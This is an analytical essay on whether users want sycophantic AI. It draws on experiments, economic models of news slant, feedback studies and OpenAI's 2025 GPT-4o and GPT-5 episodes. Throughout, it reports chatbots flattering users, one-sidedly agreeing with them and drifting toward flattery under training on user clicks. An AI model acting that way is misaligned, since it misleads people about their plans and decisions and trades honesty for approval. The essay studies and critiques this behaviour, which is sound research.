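Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that chatbots may already provide about as much validation as users want. The results fit that idea. A little more flattery made users slightly less satisfied, as we would expect if they were already close to their preferred level.

But comparing two levels of flattery isn't enough to find the level people like best. Suppose each user has an ideal share of supporting arguments and likes a chatbot less the further it is from that ideal, in either direction. Everyone whose ideal is below 69.5 per cent, the midpoint between the baseline's 62 per cent and the more sycophantic version's 77, would prefer the baseline. That includes someone whose ideal is 65 per cent, who wants more support than the baseline gives, and someone whose ideal is 20 per cent, who wants much less.

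The experiment didn't include a chatbot that raised mostly opposing arguments, which could have distinguished between these people, so the results don't show that anyone wanted criticism. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people could choose a challenging AI, but just over half chose the agreeable one. Those conversations were about personal problems, and people may prefer a different level of flattery when they need a tax calculation.

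The more sycophantic chatbot also stated fewer facts and gave the right answer less often when there was one. Participants may have marked it down for that rather than for the flattery, in which case they might have accepted the same flattery from a chatbot that was as helpful as the less sycophantic one.

The decisions were also impersonal. Few people's self-image depends on how they divide money between a savings account and a stock fund, so they may have taken little pleasure in being told they were right. The lunch entrepreneur has more at stake emotionally and might want more praise. The average could also be close to zero because one group wanted more flattery and another wanted less.

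### How sycophantic advice affected decisions

Critics of sycophantic AI worry that it pushes people further in the direction they were already leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers what would happen in the experiment if the chatbot was sycophantic, and 82 per cent predicted that people with opposite leanings would end up further apart.

The baseline chatbot brought the two sides 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they were among people who hadn't chatted, with each side moving about 0.1 towards the other. Part of this may come from the three decisions that offered only two options, where any added randomness makes the groups look more alike. When the researchers used people's certainty about those decisions instead of their choices, the overall figure fell to about 0.14. The baseline chatbot also made people more accurate on questions that had a correct answer.

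The more sycophantic chatbot left the two sides about as far apart as they would have been without a chat. The extra flattery cancelled most of the convergence but didn't drive people to extremes. On decisions with no correct answer, the chatbot also made people more certain that they had chosen well than the baseline did, even though they found it slightly less useful overall.

Conlon and Schwardmann propose a model of how slanted advice could bring people together, in which users expect flattery and allow for it. Suppose the entrepreneur thinks they should cook 60 lunches on the first day and a business partner thinks 40. The chatbot's own estimate is 50, but it shifts its answer by 5 towards what the user already believes, so it tells the entrepreneur 55 and the partner 45.

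If both expect a slant of 5, they correct for it and get the chatbot's real estimate of 50. If they then give that estimate and their own opinion equal weight, the entrepreneur settles on 55 and the partner on 45. The gap between them shrinks from 20 lunches to 10.

Now suppose the slant is 10 but they still expect 5. They correct for only half of it and settle on 57.5 and 42.5, so the gap shrinks only to 15. The same thing happens if the slant is 5 and they expect none. In general:

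change in the gap = *w* × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

Here *w* is the weight people give to the advice, which is one half in the example. The gap grows only if the unexpected part of the slant is more than half of the original disagreement, or 10 lunches in this case.

The model is consistent with people converging less when they used the more sycophantic chatbot, which flattered them more than they were used to. It is also consistent with the baseline chatbot bringing people who used AI at least weekly 0.26 standard deviations closer together, compared with 0.10 for less frequent users, who may not have learned to expect flattery. But frequent users could differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that they were correcting for flattery.

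Even in the model, unpredictable flattery does some harm, because people who don't know how much to subtract give the advice less weight, including the useful part. The model also treats advice as a single number that a user can adjust. However, if a chatbot leaves the drivers' wages out of its review, the entrepreneur can suspect that the review is too kind but can't work out what is missing.

The model also doesn't explain why anyone would want flattery, because the users in it care only about making the right decision and get no pleasure from believing praise.

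### Are companies making their models more flattering?

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies, including models behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. They sent each model 60 opening messages, two for each of the 30 decisions, with the user leaning a different way in each. They then used AI to count the arguments for and against the user's leaning in the model's first reply.

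Each of the 102 models gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. About 74 per cent were less sycophantic than the experiment's baseline, and all 102 were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy fell by an estimated 0.24 percentage points a year since 2024, which is not a significant trend. Separate ratings of flattery and agreement showed no significant trend either.

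This is good evidence against a steady increase in one-sided advice on decisions like these. But most of the models ran with the researchers' instructions instead of the ones companies use in their products, and the test covered only the first reply. The AI also found no arguments on either side in 27 per cent of cases, which the researchers counted as an even split. And a model that gives balanced investment advice might still overpraise the entrepreneur's lunch plan.

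Companies could have an incentive to flatter even if the level of flattery stays flat. Training on users' approval may push models towards flattery while complaints push them back, as when OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable update in 2025.

### What happens when companies train on preferences

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) tested how training on people's choices changes a model. They trained copies of a small version of Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, on the ratings PRISM's participants gave in 2023.

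One copy of a Llama model learned from everyone's combined preferences, and another also learned to adjust to each individual. A third Llama model had no extra training but received a written description of the user.

In September 2025, 530 of the original participants came back and tried all three, along with the standard model, without knowing which was which. They discussed four subjects: a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional well-being. For each subject, they picked the best of four opening replies, talked to all the models for at least two minutes, rated them from 0 to 100 and bid up to $10 for a weekly subscription to each.

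| Model | Picked for its opening reply | Rating compared with the standard model | Weekly bid compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.0% | – | – |
| Trained on everyone's preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Trained to adjust to each person | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

Participants preferred both trained models, which were also more sycophantic. On a scale from 1 to 10, an AI grader scored them 0.50 points higher than the untrained models for sycophancy, 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking (behaving like a friend instead of a tool), and 0.46 points higher for giving specific answers. The trained models also wrote longer replies.

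People's ratings were 2.25 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy and 4.88 points higher for each extra point of specificity, with length and the other traits held constant.

Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate of flattery's contribution. Half a point of extra sycophancy corresponds to about 1.1 rating points, or between a fifth and a quarter of the trained models' lead over the standard model. By the same calculation, more specific answers correspond to about 2.2 points. But these are correlations, because the researchers didn't vary sycophancy by itself. Someone who already agrees with an AI may get more agreeable replies and also give higher ratings.

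No participant paid anything, although the instructions said that the researchers would pick a model at random and sell participants a subscription at cost if their bid was high enough. Participants answered practice questions that checked whether they understood the rules, and learned only at the end that the researchers couldn't provide subscriptions. They therefore had a reason to bid honestly if they believed the instructions, but the paper's main text calls the bids hypothetical.

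The extra 33 to 43 cents was about 11 to 15% of the average bid of $2.96 a week. But it was for everything that training had changed, including the longer and more specific answers, so the experiment doesn't show what people would pay for flattery alone.

People's behaviour differed less between models than their ratings and bids did. They wrote more to the model that adjusted to them than to the standard one, but they did not write more to the model trained on everyone's preferences. Although they preferred the more sycophantic models, few behaved sycophantically themselves. An AI grader gave 90 per cent of participants the lowest possible score for seeking validation or praising the AI. When users became more sycophantic, the models tended to do the same in their next reply.

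These results don't necessarily conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's. Conlon and Schwardmann's extra instruction added flattery and removed facts, while Kirk and colleagues' training added flattery and made answers more specific. Users may have disliked the first change and liked the second because they care more about information than flattery. The standard Llama model may also have been less flattering than Conlon and Schwardmann's to begin with, which would have left more room for improvement, but the two experiments measured sycophancy differently, so their starting levels are hard to compare.

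If people prefer a new version of a company's AI, the company can't tell from overall ratings and sales which changes they liked. To find out whether flattery was one of them, it would have to measure flattery separately and test versions that differ mainly in how much they flatter.

### Two theories from the newspaper business

Economists have long argued about why newspapers slant the news towards what their readers already believe. Applied to AI, two of their theories lead to different predictions about whether competition will make chatbots more honest.

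*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) assumes that readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. When readers share a belief, competition makes newspapers cheaper but no more accurate, because every paper slants the same way. When readers disagree, as they do about politics, different papers serve different camps and slant towards the extremes. Someone who reads all of them can still form an unbiased picture.

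Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro offered another explanation in 2006. In their model, readers want the truth but can't tell which newspapers are reliable, so they judge a newspaper partly by whether its stories sound plausible. A newspaper that contradicts their beliefs seems less competent, even when it is right. Newspapers therefore slant their stories to protect their reputations, but they do so less when readers can find out what happened.

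The lunch plan shows how this could work for a chatbot. Suppose the entrepreneur thinks the plan has a 60 per cent chance of success. Suppose also that half of all chatbots are experts that are always right, and the rest are mediocre ones that are right 70 per cent of the time. The entrepreneur doesn't know which kind they are using but assumes it gives its honest opinion. By Bayes' rule, praise raises the estimated chance that it is an expert from 50 to 53 per cent, and criticism lowers it to 47. If the entrepreneur never finds out who was right, even a mediocre chatbot that has spotted a problem will seem more expert if it praises the plan.

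Now suppose the entrepreneur will learn whether the plan succeeded before deciding whether to use the chatbot again. A correct verdict raises the estimated chance that the chatbot is an expert to 59 per cent, and a wrong one lowers it to zero. If a mediocre chatbot concludes that the plan will fail, it has a 61 per cent chance of being right, so criticism is now better for its reputation than praise.

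Newspaper sales can't easily show which theory is right. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007) found that right-wing papers in the United States sold relatively better in areas with more Republicans, while left-wing papers sold relatively worse there. People might choose papers that share their politics because they enjoy agreement or because they think those papers are more accurate.

Parts of the AI market resemble the news market Mullainathan and Shleifer describe. People disagree about politics, but many hope their own ideas are good, so every company has a similar reason to flatter. This would explain why all 102 models favoured the user's side despite competition among 17 companies. Users also can't get an unbiased picture just by consulting several chatbots, as they could by reading several newspapers, because each chatbot adapts to what they say. The entrepreneur could ask three chatbots and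 get similar encouragement from each. Users would probably do better to hide their own opinion or ask for the case against it.

The emphasis on reputation fits other uses better. Programmers can run a chatbot's code and quickly see whether it works, and accountants can check its figures. If the chatbot keeps making mistakes, both can switch to a rival. This gives companies a reason to make their chatbots accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were also keener to use AI when a question had a correct answer.

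That pressure is much weaker for a business plan, which may take a year to fail and could fail for many reasons. It is weaker still for advice about a quarrel, since people rarely learn what would have happened if they had apologised. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the agreeable AI's advice on their conflicts as better and trusted its competence more, as the reputation theory predicts. Chatbots may therefore become more honest about code and calculations while still flattering people about their plans and conduct.

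Telling users how much a chatbot slants its advice could help separate the two theories. People who enjoy agreement for its own sake might keep using a flattering chatbot, while those who had mistaken agreement for accuracy should become less interested in it. Companies would then have less reason to supply flattery.

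## Does the way criticism is delivered change the demand for it?

When people rate a critical chatbot poorly, they may dislike its manner, its verdict or both. Naveed and Fain couldn't tell which caused their objective persona's low ratings. Rewording criticism could make it more welcome if manner is the problem, but it won't help much if people dislike the verdict itself.

Researchers can separate the effect of manner from the effect of the verdict by building four chatbots instead of two. One would warmly tell the lunch entrepreneur that the plan is ready, and another would say so flatly. The other two would point out the missing wages, one warmly and one flatly. Researchers would compare the warm versions with the flat ones to measure the effect of manner, and the approving versions with the critical ones to measure the effect of the verdict. They could also see whether warmth increases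 demand for criticism more than it increases demand for approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* matched the tone of the responses it compared, and Cheng and colleagues tested warm and neutral styles. Both studies suggest that warmth plays only a small part in people's preference for agreement. Other researchers have studied different ways of delivering criticism, such as paying compliments, putting praise first or explaining the reason for the criticism.

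### Compliments and agreement

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) randomly assigned 224 Americans to talk with one of four chatbots about driverless cars for about six minutes. They instructed two of the chatbots to be warm and to praise people with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and the other two to stay neutral and professional. Within each pair, one chatbot adopted the participant's opinion and argued for it, while the other kept setting out both sides.

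Participants then rated how artificial, insincere and eager to please the chatbot seemed. The researchers reversed these ratings to get an authenticity score from 1 to 7.

| Manner | Agreed with the participant | Gave both sides | Effect of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 | −0.48 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 | +0.38 |

Agreeing made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. People who found a chatbot more authentic also trusted it more, so combining compliments with agreement lowered trust by making the chatbot seem less authentic. But agreement also made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws, and compliments made the chatbot seem more like a person. These reactions were associated with higher trust, so the experiment doesn't show that people trusted the flattering chatbot least overall.

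Participants' comments suggest why manner mattered. Of those who got the complimentary, agreeable chatbot, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man". But a participant whose neutral chatbot agreed with him thought it did so because he was making good points. Sun says in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) that this quieter kind of influence is much harder to detect. Someone who complains about a chatbot's effusive praise may therefore be satisfied with one that agrees just as much in a plainer tone.

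These results warrant some caution, partly because participants rated the complimentary chatbots as only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 versus 4.81 out of seven). The neutral chatbots were also more formal, which may have affected how authentic they seemed. None of the four chatbots criticised anyone's work, and presenting the case for and against driverless cars is much gentler than telling someone that their budget is wrong.

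### Does warmth make an AI less honest?

Even if people would take criticism better from a warm AI, training a model to be warm could make it less likely to criticise them. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

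The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap grew to 11.9 points.

The warm models were also more sycophantic. The researchers added wrong suggestions to some questions, such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." On these questions, the warm models had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals.

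To check whether any further training would have done the same damage, the researchers trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth caused the damage.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, some with the original replies and some with warmer ones. Training on the original replies harmed the models about as much as training on the warmer ones, and sometimes more. For example, one model's accuracy on common misconceptions fell from 74 to 65 per cent with either kind. Shi and colleagues mainly blame a mismatch between the long conversations used for training and the short questions used for testing.

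Both teams could be right about the models they tested. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold-style check on larger models, which may withstand this kind of training better, and compared warm replies with cold ones rather than with unaltered ones. Their warm style included "validating language" as well as sympathy and informality, so some of the extra sycophancy may have come from teaching the models to validate people, which a friendly critic doesn't need to do.

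### Keeping the warmth and the honesty

Shi and colleagues also trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, with a tone suited to each task: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, warm for emotional support, and firm where the model might be tempted to agree with a mistaken user. This reduced accuracy much less overall than making every reply warm, and the models were more honest. All three scored higher with the varied tone on a test of whether models under pressure contradict the answers they otherwise give. But sycophancy remained severe. The most improved model resisted it in 9.6 per cent of test cases, up from 3.7 per cent.

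Changing a model's instructions has worked better. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), one AI played users who pressured a chatbot over five messages, and another AI judged the replies. The judge checked 390 conversations for sycophancy. In another 110, it checked whether the chatbot acknowledged what users had said about their feelings and circumstances, represented it accurately and respected their choices.

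The table shows how often two of the models failed each check. They are Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra.

| Instructions | Gemini: sycophancy | Gemini: handling of feelings | GPT-6-Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6-Astra: handling of feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Be accurate and warm | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

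The accuracy-first instructions reduced sycophancy in all eight models the researchers tested, but made all eight worse at handling feelings. The balanced instructions, which they tried on four models, cut sycophancy by about half or more without making the models colder, but left it 5 to 18 points higher than the accuracy-first instructions did.

The researchers wrote the balanced instructions to do well on their own scoring rules, so the results may overstate how well the instructions work. The experiment shows that a chatbot can hold its position most of the time and still be kind, but because no people took part, it doesn't show whether anyone would be more willing to hear criticism from it.

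The amount of warmth also matters. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) had an AI edit healthcare replies to make them more empathetic. Modest edits preserved more than 90 per cent of the facts. A request for "extreme" empathy nearly doubled the length and lowered precision by 13 percentage points. Precision here is roughly the share of facts in the edited reply that came from the original.

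### High standards and a vote of confidence

The best evidence that wording can make people act on criticism comes from *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2013), a study of 44 American pupils aged 12 and 13, half of them Black and half White. The pupils wrote essays about a personal hero, and their teachers, all White, returned the essays with criticisms and corrections.

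The researchers randomly attached one of two handwritten notes from the teacher to each essay. One explained that the teacher was commenting because "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them". The other said only that the comments were to give the pupil feedback. The teachers didn't know who got which note, and the pupils didn't know they were in an experiment. The pupils had about a week to hand in a revised essay if they wanted to.

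| Pupils | Revised after the high-standards note | Revised after the neutral note |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 64% (7 of 11) | 27% (3 of 11) |
| White | 82% (9 of 11) | 64% (7 of 11) |

The figures, adjusted for the pupils' sex, teacher and first-draft marks, were 71 against 17 per cent for Black pupils and 87 against 62 per cent for White pupils. Only the difference among Black pupils was statistically significant. But the experiment didn't detect a difference between the two groups in how much the note helped, and with 11 pupils per cell it was very unlikely to.

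The following year, the researchers repeated the experiment with 44 new pupils, who all had to revise. Those who got the high-standards note made 4.9 of the teacher's suggested corrections on average, compared with 2.6 for the others. Both Black and White pupils made more corrections if they got the note. Black pupils who got it also scored higher on their final essays, with 11.5 out of 15 compared with 9.3 for those who didn't.

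Yeager and colleagues think the note worked because a Black pupil whose White teacher covers an essay in corrections may wonder whether the teacher is prejudiced, and the note gives a better explanation for the corrections. In both years, the note mainly helped Black pupils who had trusted the school least beforehand.

*Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (2024) gave 94 undergraduates either a similar message or a neutral one and did not reproduce the earlier results. Students in both groups already trusted their instructors and the institution, so the message may have had little suspicion to remove.

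Larger tests are still lacking. Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues (2025) describe the earlier evidence in *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback* as laboratory work and small field experiments. They developed an online course that teaches the method and piloted it with 36 teachers, but the pilot examined how teachers responded to the course, not whether their pupils did better.

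### Praise before criticism

A more familiar way to soften criticism is to begin with praise. Yeager and colleagues describe a 1999 laboratory experiment by Geoffrey Cohen, Claude Steele and Lee Ross, in which a White critic assessed essays by Black and White college students. Some students got only criticism, some got praise first, and some got criticism and were told that the standards were high and that they could meet them.

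Praising Black students before criticizing them did not improve their reactions compared with criticism alone. The high-standards message made them less likely to suspect the critic of bias and more motivated to revise, though the researchers measured only self-reported motivation. White students responded much the same either way. In two follow-up experiments, neither high standards nor assurance was enough on its own.

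Praise may fail because people look for its motive. Yeager and colleagues warn that pupils can take generous praise for mediocre work as a sign that the teacher expects little of them. Sun and Wang's participants were similarly suspicious of compliments from a chatbot that also agreed with everything. But some liked a chatbot that acknowledged their view before offering another, so showing that the critic has listened may help more than opening with a compliment.

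Supporting arguments don't seem to prepare people for opposing ones either. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that supporting arguments made opposing ones more persuasive in the conversations they studied, although this evidence is correlational.

Opening with praise can also hide the criticism. Pulipaka and colleagues count a reply as sycophantic if it starts by saying a draft looks good and buries the main objection among minor edits. If a chatbot praised the entrepreneur's market research for three paragraphs and then mentioned the drivers' wages between two spelling corrections, the entrepreneur might miss the main objection.

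### Would it work coming from a chatbot?

Of these approaches, only combining high standards with assurance has made people act on criticism in an experiment, and only among small groups of schoolchildren, who got the criticism whether they wanted it or not. Nobody has shown that the same message would make people more likely to ask for criticism or to choose a critical chatbot over an agreeable one.

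Two teams have suggested other approaches but did not test whether they make criticism easier to accept. Sun and Wang suggest that chatbots should tell users when they are adapting to the users' opinions, and let users control how much they adapt. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies.

Assurance may help beginners. Finkelstein and Fishbach argue that beginners use feedback partly to decide whether they are capable of something. A critic who names a fault and adds "you can fix this" tells them that they are.

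But the assurance has to be believable. Yeager and colleagues included only pupils with average grades of B or C, because the note might have seemed odd to those with top marks and insincere to those who were failing. A teacher has months of a pupil's work to judge from, but a chatbot that has seen one budget has little basis for saying it knows the entrepreneur can run a company. If it says so to everyone, the assurance becomes another form of flattery. It could more honestly say that many new businesses leave out a cost like this, and show how to work out the drivers' wages.

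## What happened to ChatGPT's usage as it became more and then less agreeable?

In 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT more agreeable and then less agreeable while hundreds of millions of people were using it. This provides evidence from real customers instead of paid participants. People seem to have used ChatGPT more as it became more agreeable, and they did not leave in large numbers when it became less agreeable. But OpenAI changed much else at the same time, so agreeableness could still have had a modest effect on usage in either direction.

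### The version that won the test

The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In spring 2025, the company was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers built many versions and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on some of its users.

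Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither the newspaper nor OpenAI's own account gives the size of this advantage. It can't be credited to flattery alone, because the update also changed ChatGPT's memory and how up to date its information was.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and thought it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI says only that some testers felt the model was slightly off, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. By both accounts, the company released HH because users in the tests had liked it.

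OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to make it less flattering, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. Neither account mentions any drop in usage.

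The restored version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. The rollback therefore removed only the most recent increase in flattery, and users who stayed had not chosen a candid chatbot over a flattering one.

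### How users' clicks shaped the model

OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to HH's training. It believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A moderate change in how much each training signal counts can reverse what the model learns, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose the main signal gives an honest review of the lunch plan 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the signal based on clicks gives the honest review 5 and the flattering one 9. If clicks count for a fifth of the total, the honest review wins by 7.4 to 6.6. The two reviews tie when clicks count for a third. If clicks count for half, the flattering review wins by 7.5 to 6.5.

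OpenAI was already training on users' preferences before it released GPT-4o in 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these choices were little better at science or reasoning in OpenAI's tests. But one version did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare models without knowing their names.

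OpenAI's internal figures showed that this approach significantly increased the number of daily users. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump". These figures are the most direct evidence that training on preferences increased usage, but they are for the approach in general, not the HH test. They also reflect the combined effect of everything the training changed, and in Kirk and colleagues' experiment such training changed more than flattery.

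### Why a test and the public can disagree

Users in the A/B tests liked HH, while many who spoke up after its release hated it. Both reactions could be genuine.

An A/B test compares averages, which can hide an unhappy minority. Suppose 60 per cent of users return the next day with the old version. One user in 20 hates the new version, and only 50 per cent of them return, but 61 per cent of the others do. The new version still has the higher average, at 60.45 per cent. According to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so one in 20 would have been 25 million people, more than enough to fill social media with complaints.

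Ratings of single replies, such as a thumbs-up on the first compliment, can also miss the effect of repetition. Suppose the first compliment gives a user one unit of pleasure and each later one gives 0.2 less than the one before. The sixth gives no pleasure, the ones after it are unpleasant, and after the twelfth the user would have been better off with no compliments.

Repetition probably isn't the whole explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants used an agreeable chatbot for three weeks without tiring of it. Complaints about HH also began almost immediately, when only heavy users could already have had too much praise.

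Short tests miss consequences that take time to appear. If ChatGPT persuades the lunch entrepreneur to launch, the entrepreneur may spend months using it to write menus and advertisements before the money runs out. A test lasting a few weeks would record only the extra use. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI said it would change how it collected feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

Publicity may also have changed how people felt about the praise. People in a small test see only their own conversations, but after the release, users could compare screenshots and discover that ChatGPT praised everybody's ideas, including the soggy cereal café. Praise means less to people who know that, as in the earlier illustration of the honest critic and the flatterer. This would explain how a version could do well in a small test and badly in public, but it is only a guess that this happened with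 HH.

### GPT-5 becomes less agreeable

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. It had trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, partly by scoring replies for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal. On prompts designed to elicit flattery, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025).

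GPT-5 was also less sycophantic in real conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports early A/B tests in which sycophancy was 69 per cent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. OpenAI could therefore have compared how many people came back to each model, but the system card's section on sycophancy gives no such figures. In the launch announcement, OpenAI says only that reducing sycophancy can sometimes lower user satisfaction, and that GPT-5 had brought other measurable gains.

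Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls users' reaction the largest backlash in OpenAI's history. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that one Reddit post, which described GPT-4o as a source of warmth through anxiety and depression, received 10,000 upvotes. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by then, or roughly 70,000 for every upvote.

Tone was only one of the complaints. OpenAI had removed the older models without notice, which disrupted some people's work. It had also introduced a router, software that decides which model answers each question. In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, Goldman (2025) blamed the router for the revolt. Altman admitted in a post, quoted by Willison (2025), that the router failed for part of the first day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

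The day after GPT-5 launched, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could select it, according to Willison. Within about a week, OpenAI had also updated GPT-5 to restore some of GPT-4o's warmth, according to The Verge, as quoted by OODA Loop. Most users therefore had the original, cooler GPT-5 for only a few days, so any effect on usage is hard to detect.

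One comparison suggests that people were more evenly divided between GPT-4o and GPT-5 than the backlash implied. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations to AI developers, had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations with both models without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4o in 48 per cent of conversations and GPT-5 in 43 per cent, and called the rest a tie. If people had liked the two models equally, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight, though Surge AI describes the result as a clear preference.

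The evaluators flagged GPT-4o for sycophancy 9 per cent of the time and GPT-5 2 per cent. They also discussed subjects where warmth should matter most, such as life advice and venting, rather than mathematics or coding. Even so, GPT-4o had at most a small advantage. Some evaluators found its compliments unnecessary, while others felt it understood them better. Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI Seems Really Confused About Why People Use ChatGPT* that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, saw the same division on Reddit, where some people loved GPT-4o and others were just as sure that GPT-5 was better.

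### Did people leave?

About a week after the launch, Altman told reporters that ChatGPT was reaching a new high in users every day. That doesn't show that people liked the new tone, because a widely publicised launch attracts curious visitors and ChatGPT was already growing quickly.

Growth then slowed. Apptopia, a company that tracks mobile apps, estimates that ChatGPT's daily users worldwide levelled off from about 10 September 2025, Grant reports in *ChatGPT hits a soft patch*. Apptopia also estimates that users were opening the app less often and spending less time in it, with average use in the United States falling from a peak of 28 minutes a day on 30 July to 20.5 minutes.

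The changes in ChatGPT's usage don't closely match the change in tone. Time in the app peaked a week before GPT-5 arrived, and the number of daily users levelled off a month after it. Google's popular image generator drew people to its Gemini app in September, and other companies released rival products. Growth in ChatGPT's daily users had also stopped for about a month the previous winter, before any of these changes, and then resumed.

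Less time in an app doesn't necessarily mean less satisfaction either. An entrepreneur who learns from the first reply that wages are missing may close ChatGPT and start fixing the budget, while one who gets compliments may stay for another half-hour.

OpenAI's managers thought the new model was hurting the company. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Turley's opinion deserves some weight because he could see internal figures that outsiders can't. But Turley also said in the announcement that the company was under the greatest competitive pressure it had ever faced, which would have been a reason to want more users whatever the chatbot's tone.

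In December Altman issued a more urgent "code red" and told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The Journal notes that these signals include one-click feedback of the kind that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI said it now balanced user feedback with expert review and other safeguards, which let it make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable.

ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and keeping subscribers remained a challenge, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI has also said, in a post reviewing its growth up to 2025, that daily and weekly users continued to reach record highs. These reports are compatible, since usage can keep growing and still miss an ambitious target.

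These figures make it unlikely that reducing flattery drove away a large share of users. But growth from other causes could easily have hidden a loss of a few per cent, and the 5 per cent goal shows that OpenAI cared about differences of that size.

### Who still wanted GPT-4o?

OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day and that most had moved to a newer model, GPT-5.2. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), reporting for Fortune, estimated that about 100,000 people still used GPT-4o, assuming ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. Some of them protested, partly because they found the newer model cold.

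The 0.1 per cent figure understates demand for GPT-4o, because free users hadn't been able to choose the model since August. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had the option.

People also tend to keep whatever model they are given. Before GPT-5, only 7 per cent of Plus subscribers used one of OpenAI's slower, more capable reasoning models each day, but within days of the launch 24 per cent did. Willison observes that the earlier figure shows how few people had used the menu to change models. Someone who preferred GPT-4o but never opened the menu wouldn't be counted in the 0.1 per cent.

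By January, OpenAI had also changed the alternatives to GPT-4o. It says that complaints from people who missed GPT-4o's warmth directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Some people may have stopped choosing GPT-4o because they had come to like a cooler chatbot, and others because the newer models had become warm enough. The figure doesn't separate these two groups, but it does show that few users cared enough about GPT-4o itself to keep selecting it.

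### Can personality settings reveal demand for candour?

After the GPT-5 launch, Altman said the real solution was to let users customise ChatGPT's style, Search Engine Journal reports. GPT-5 came with four optional personalities, Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, and by late 2025 the choices included "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

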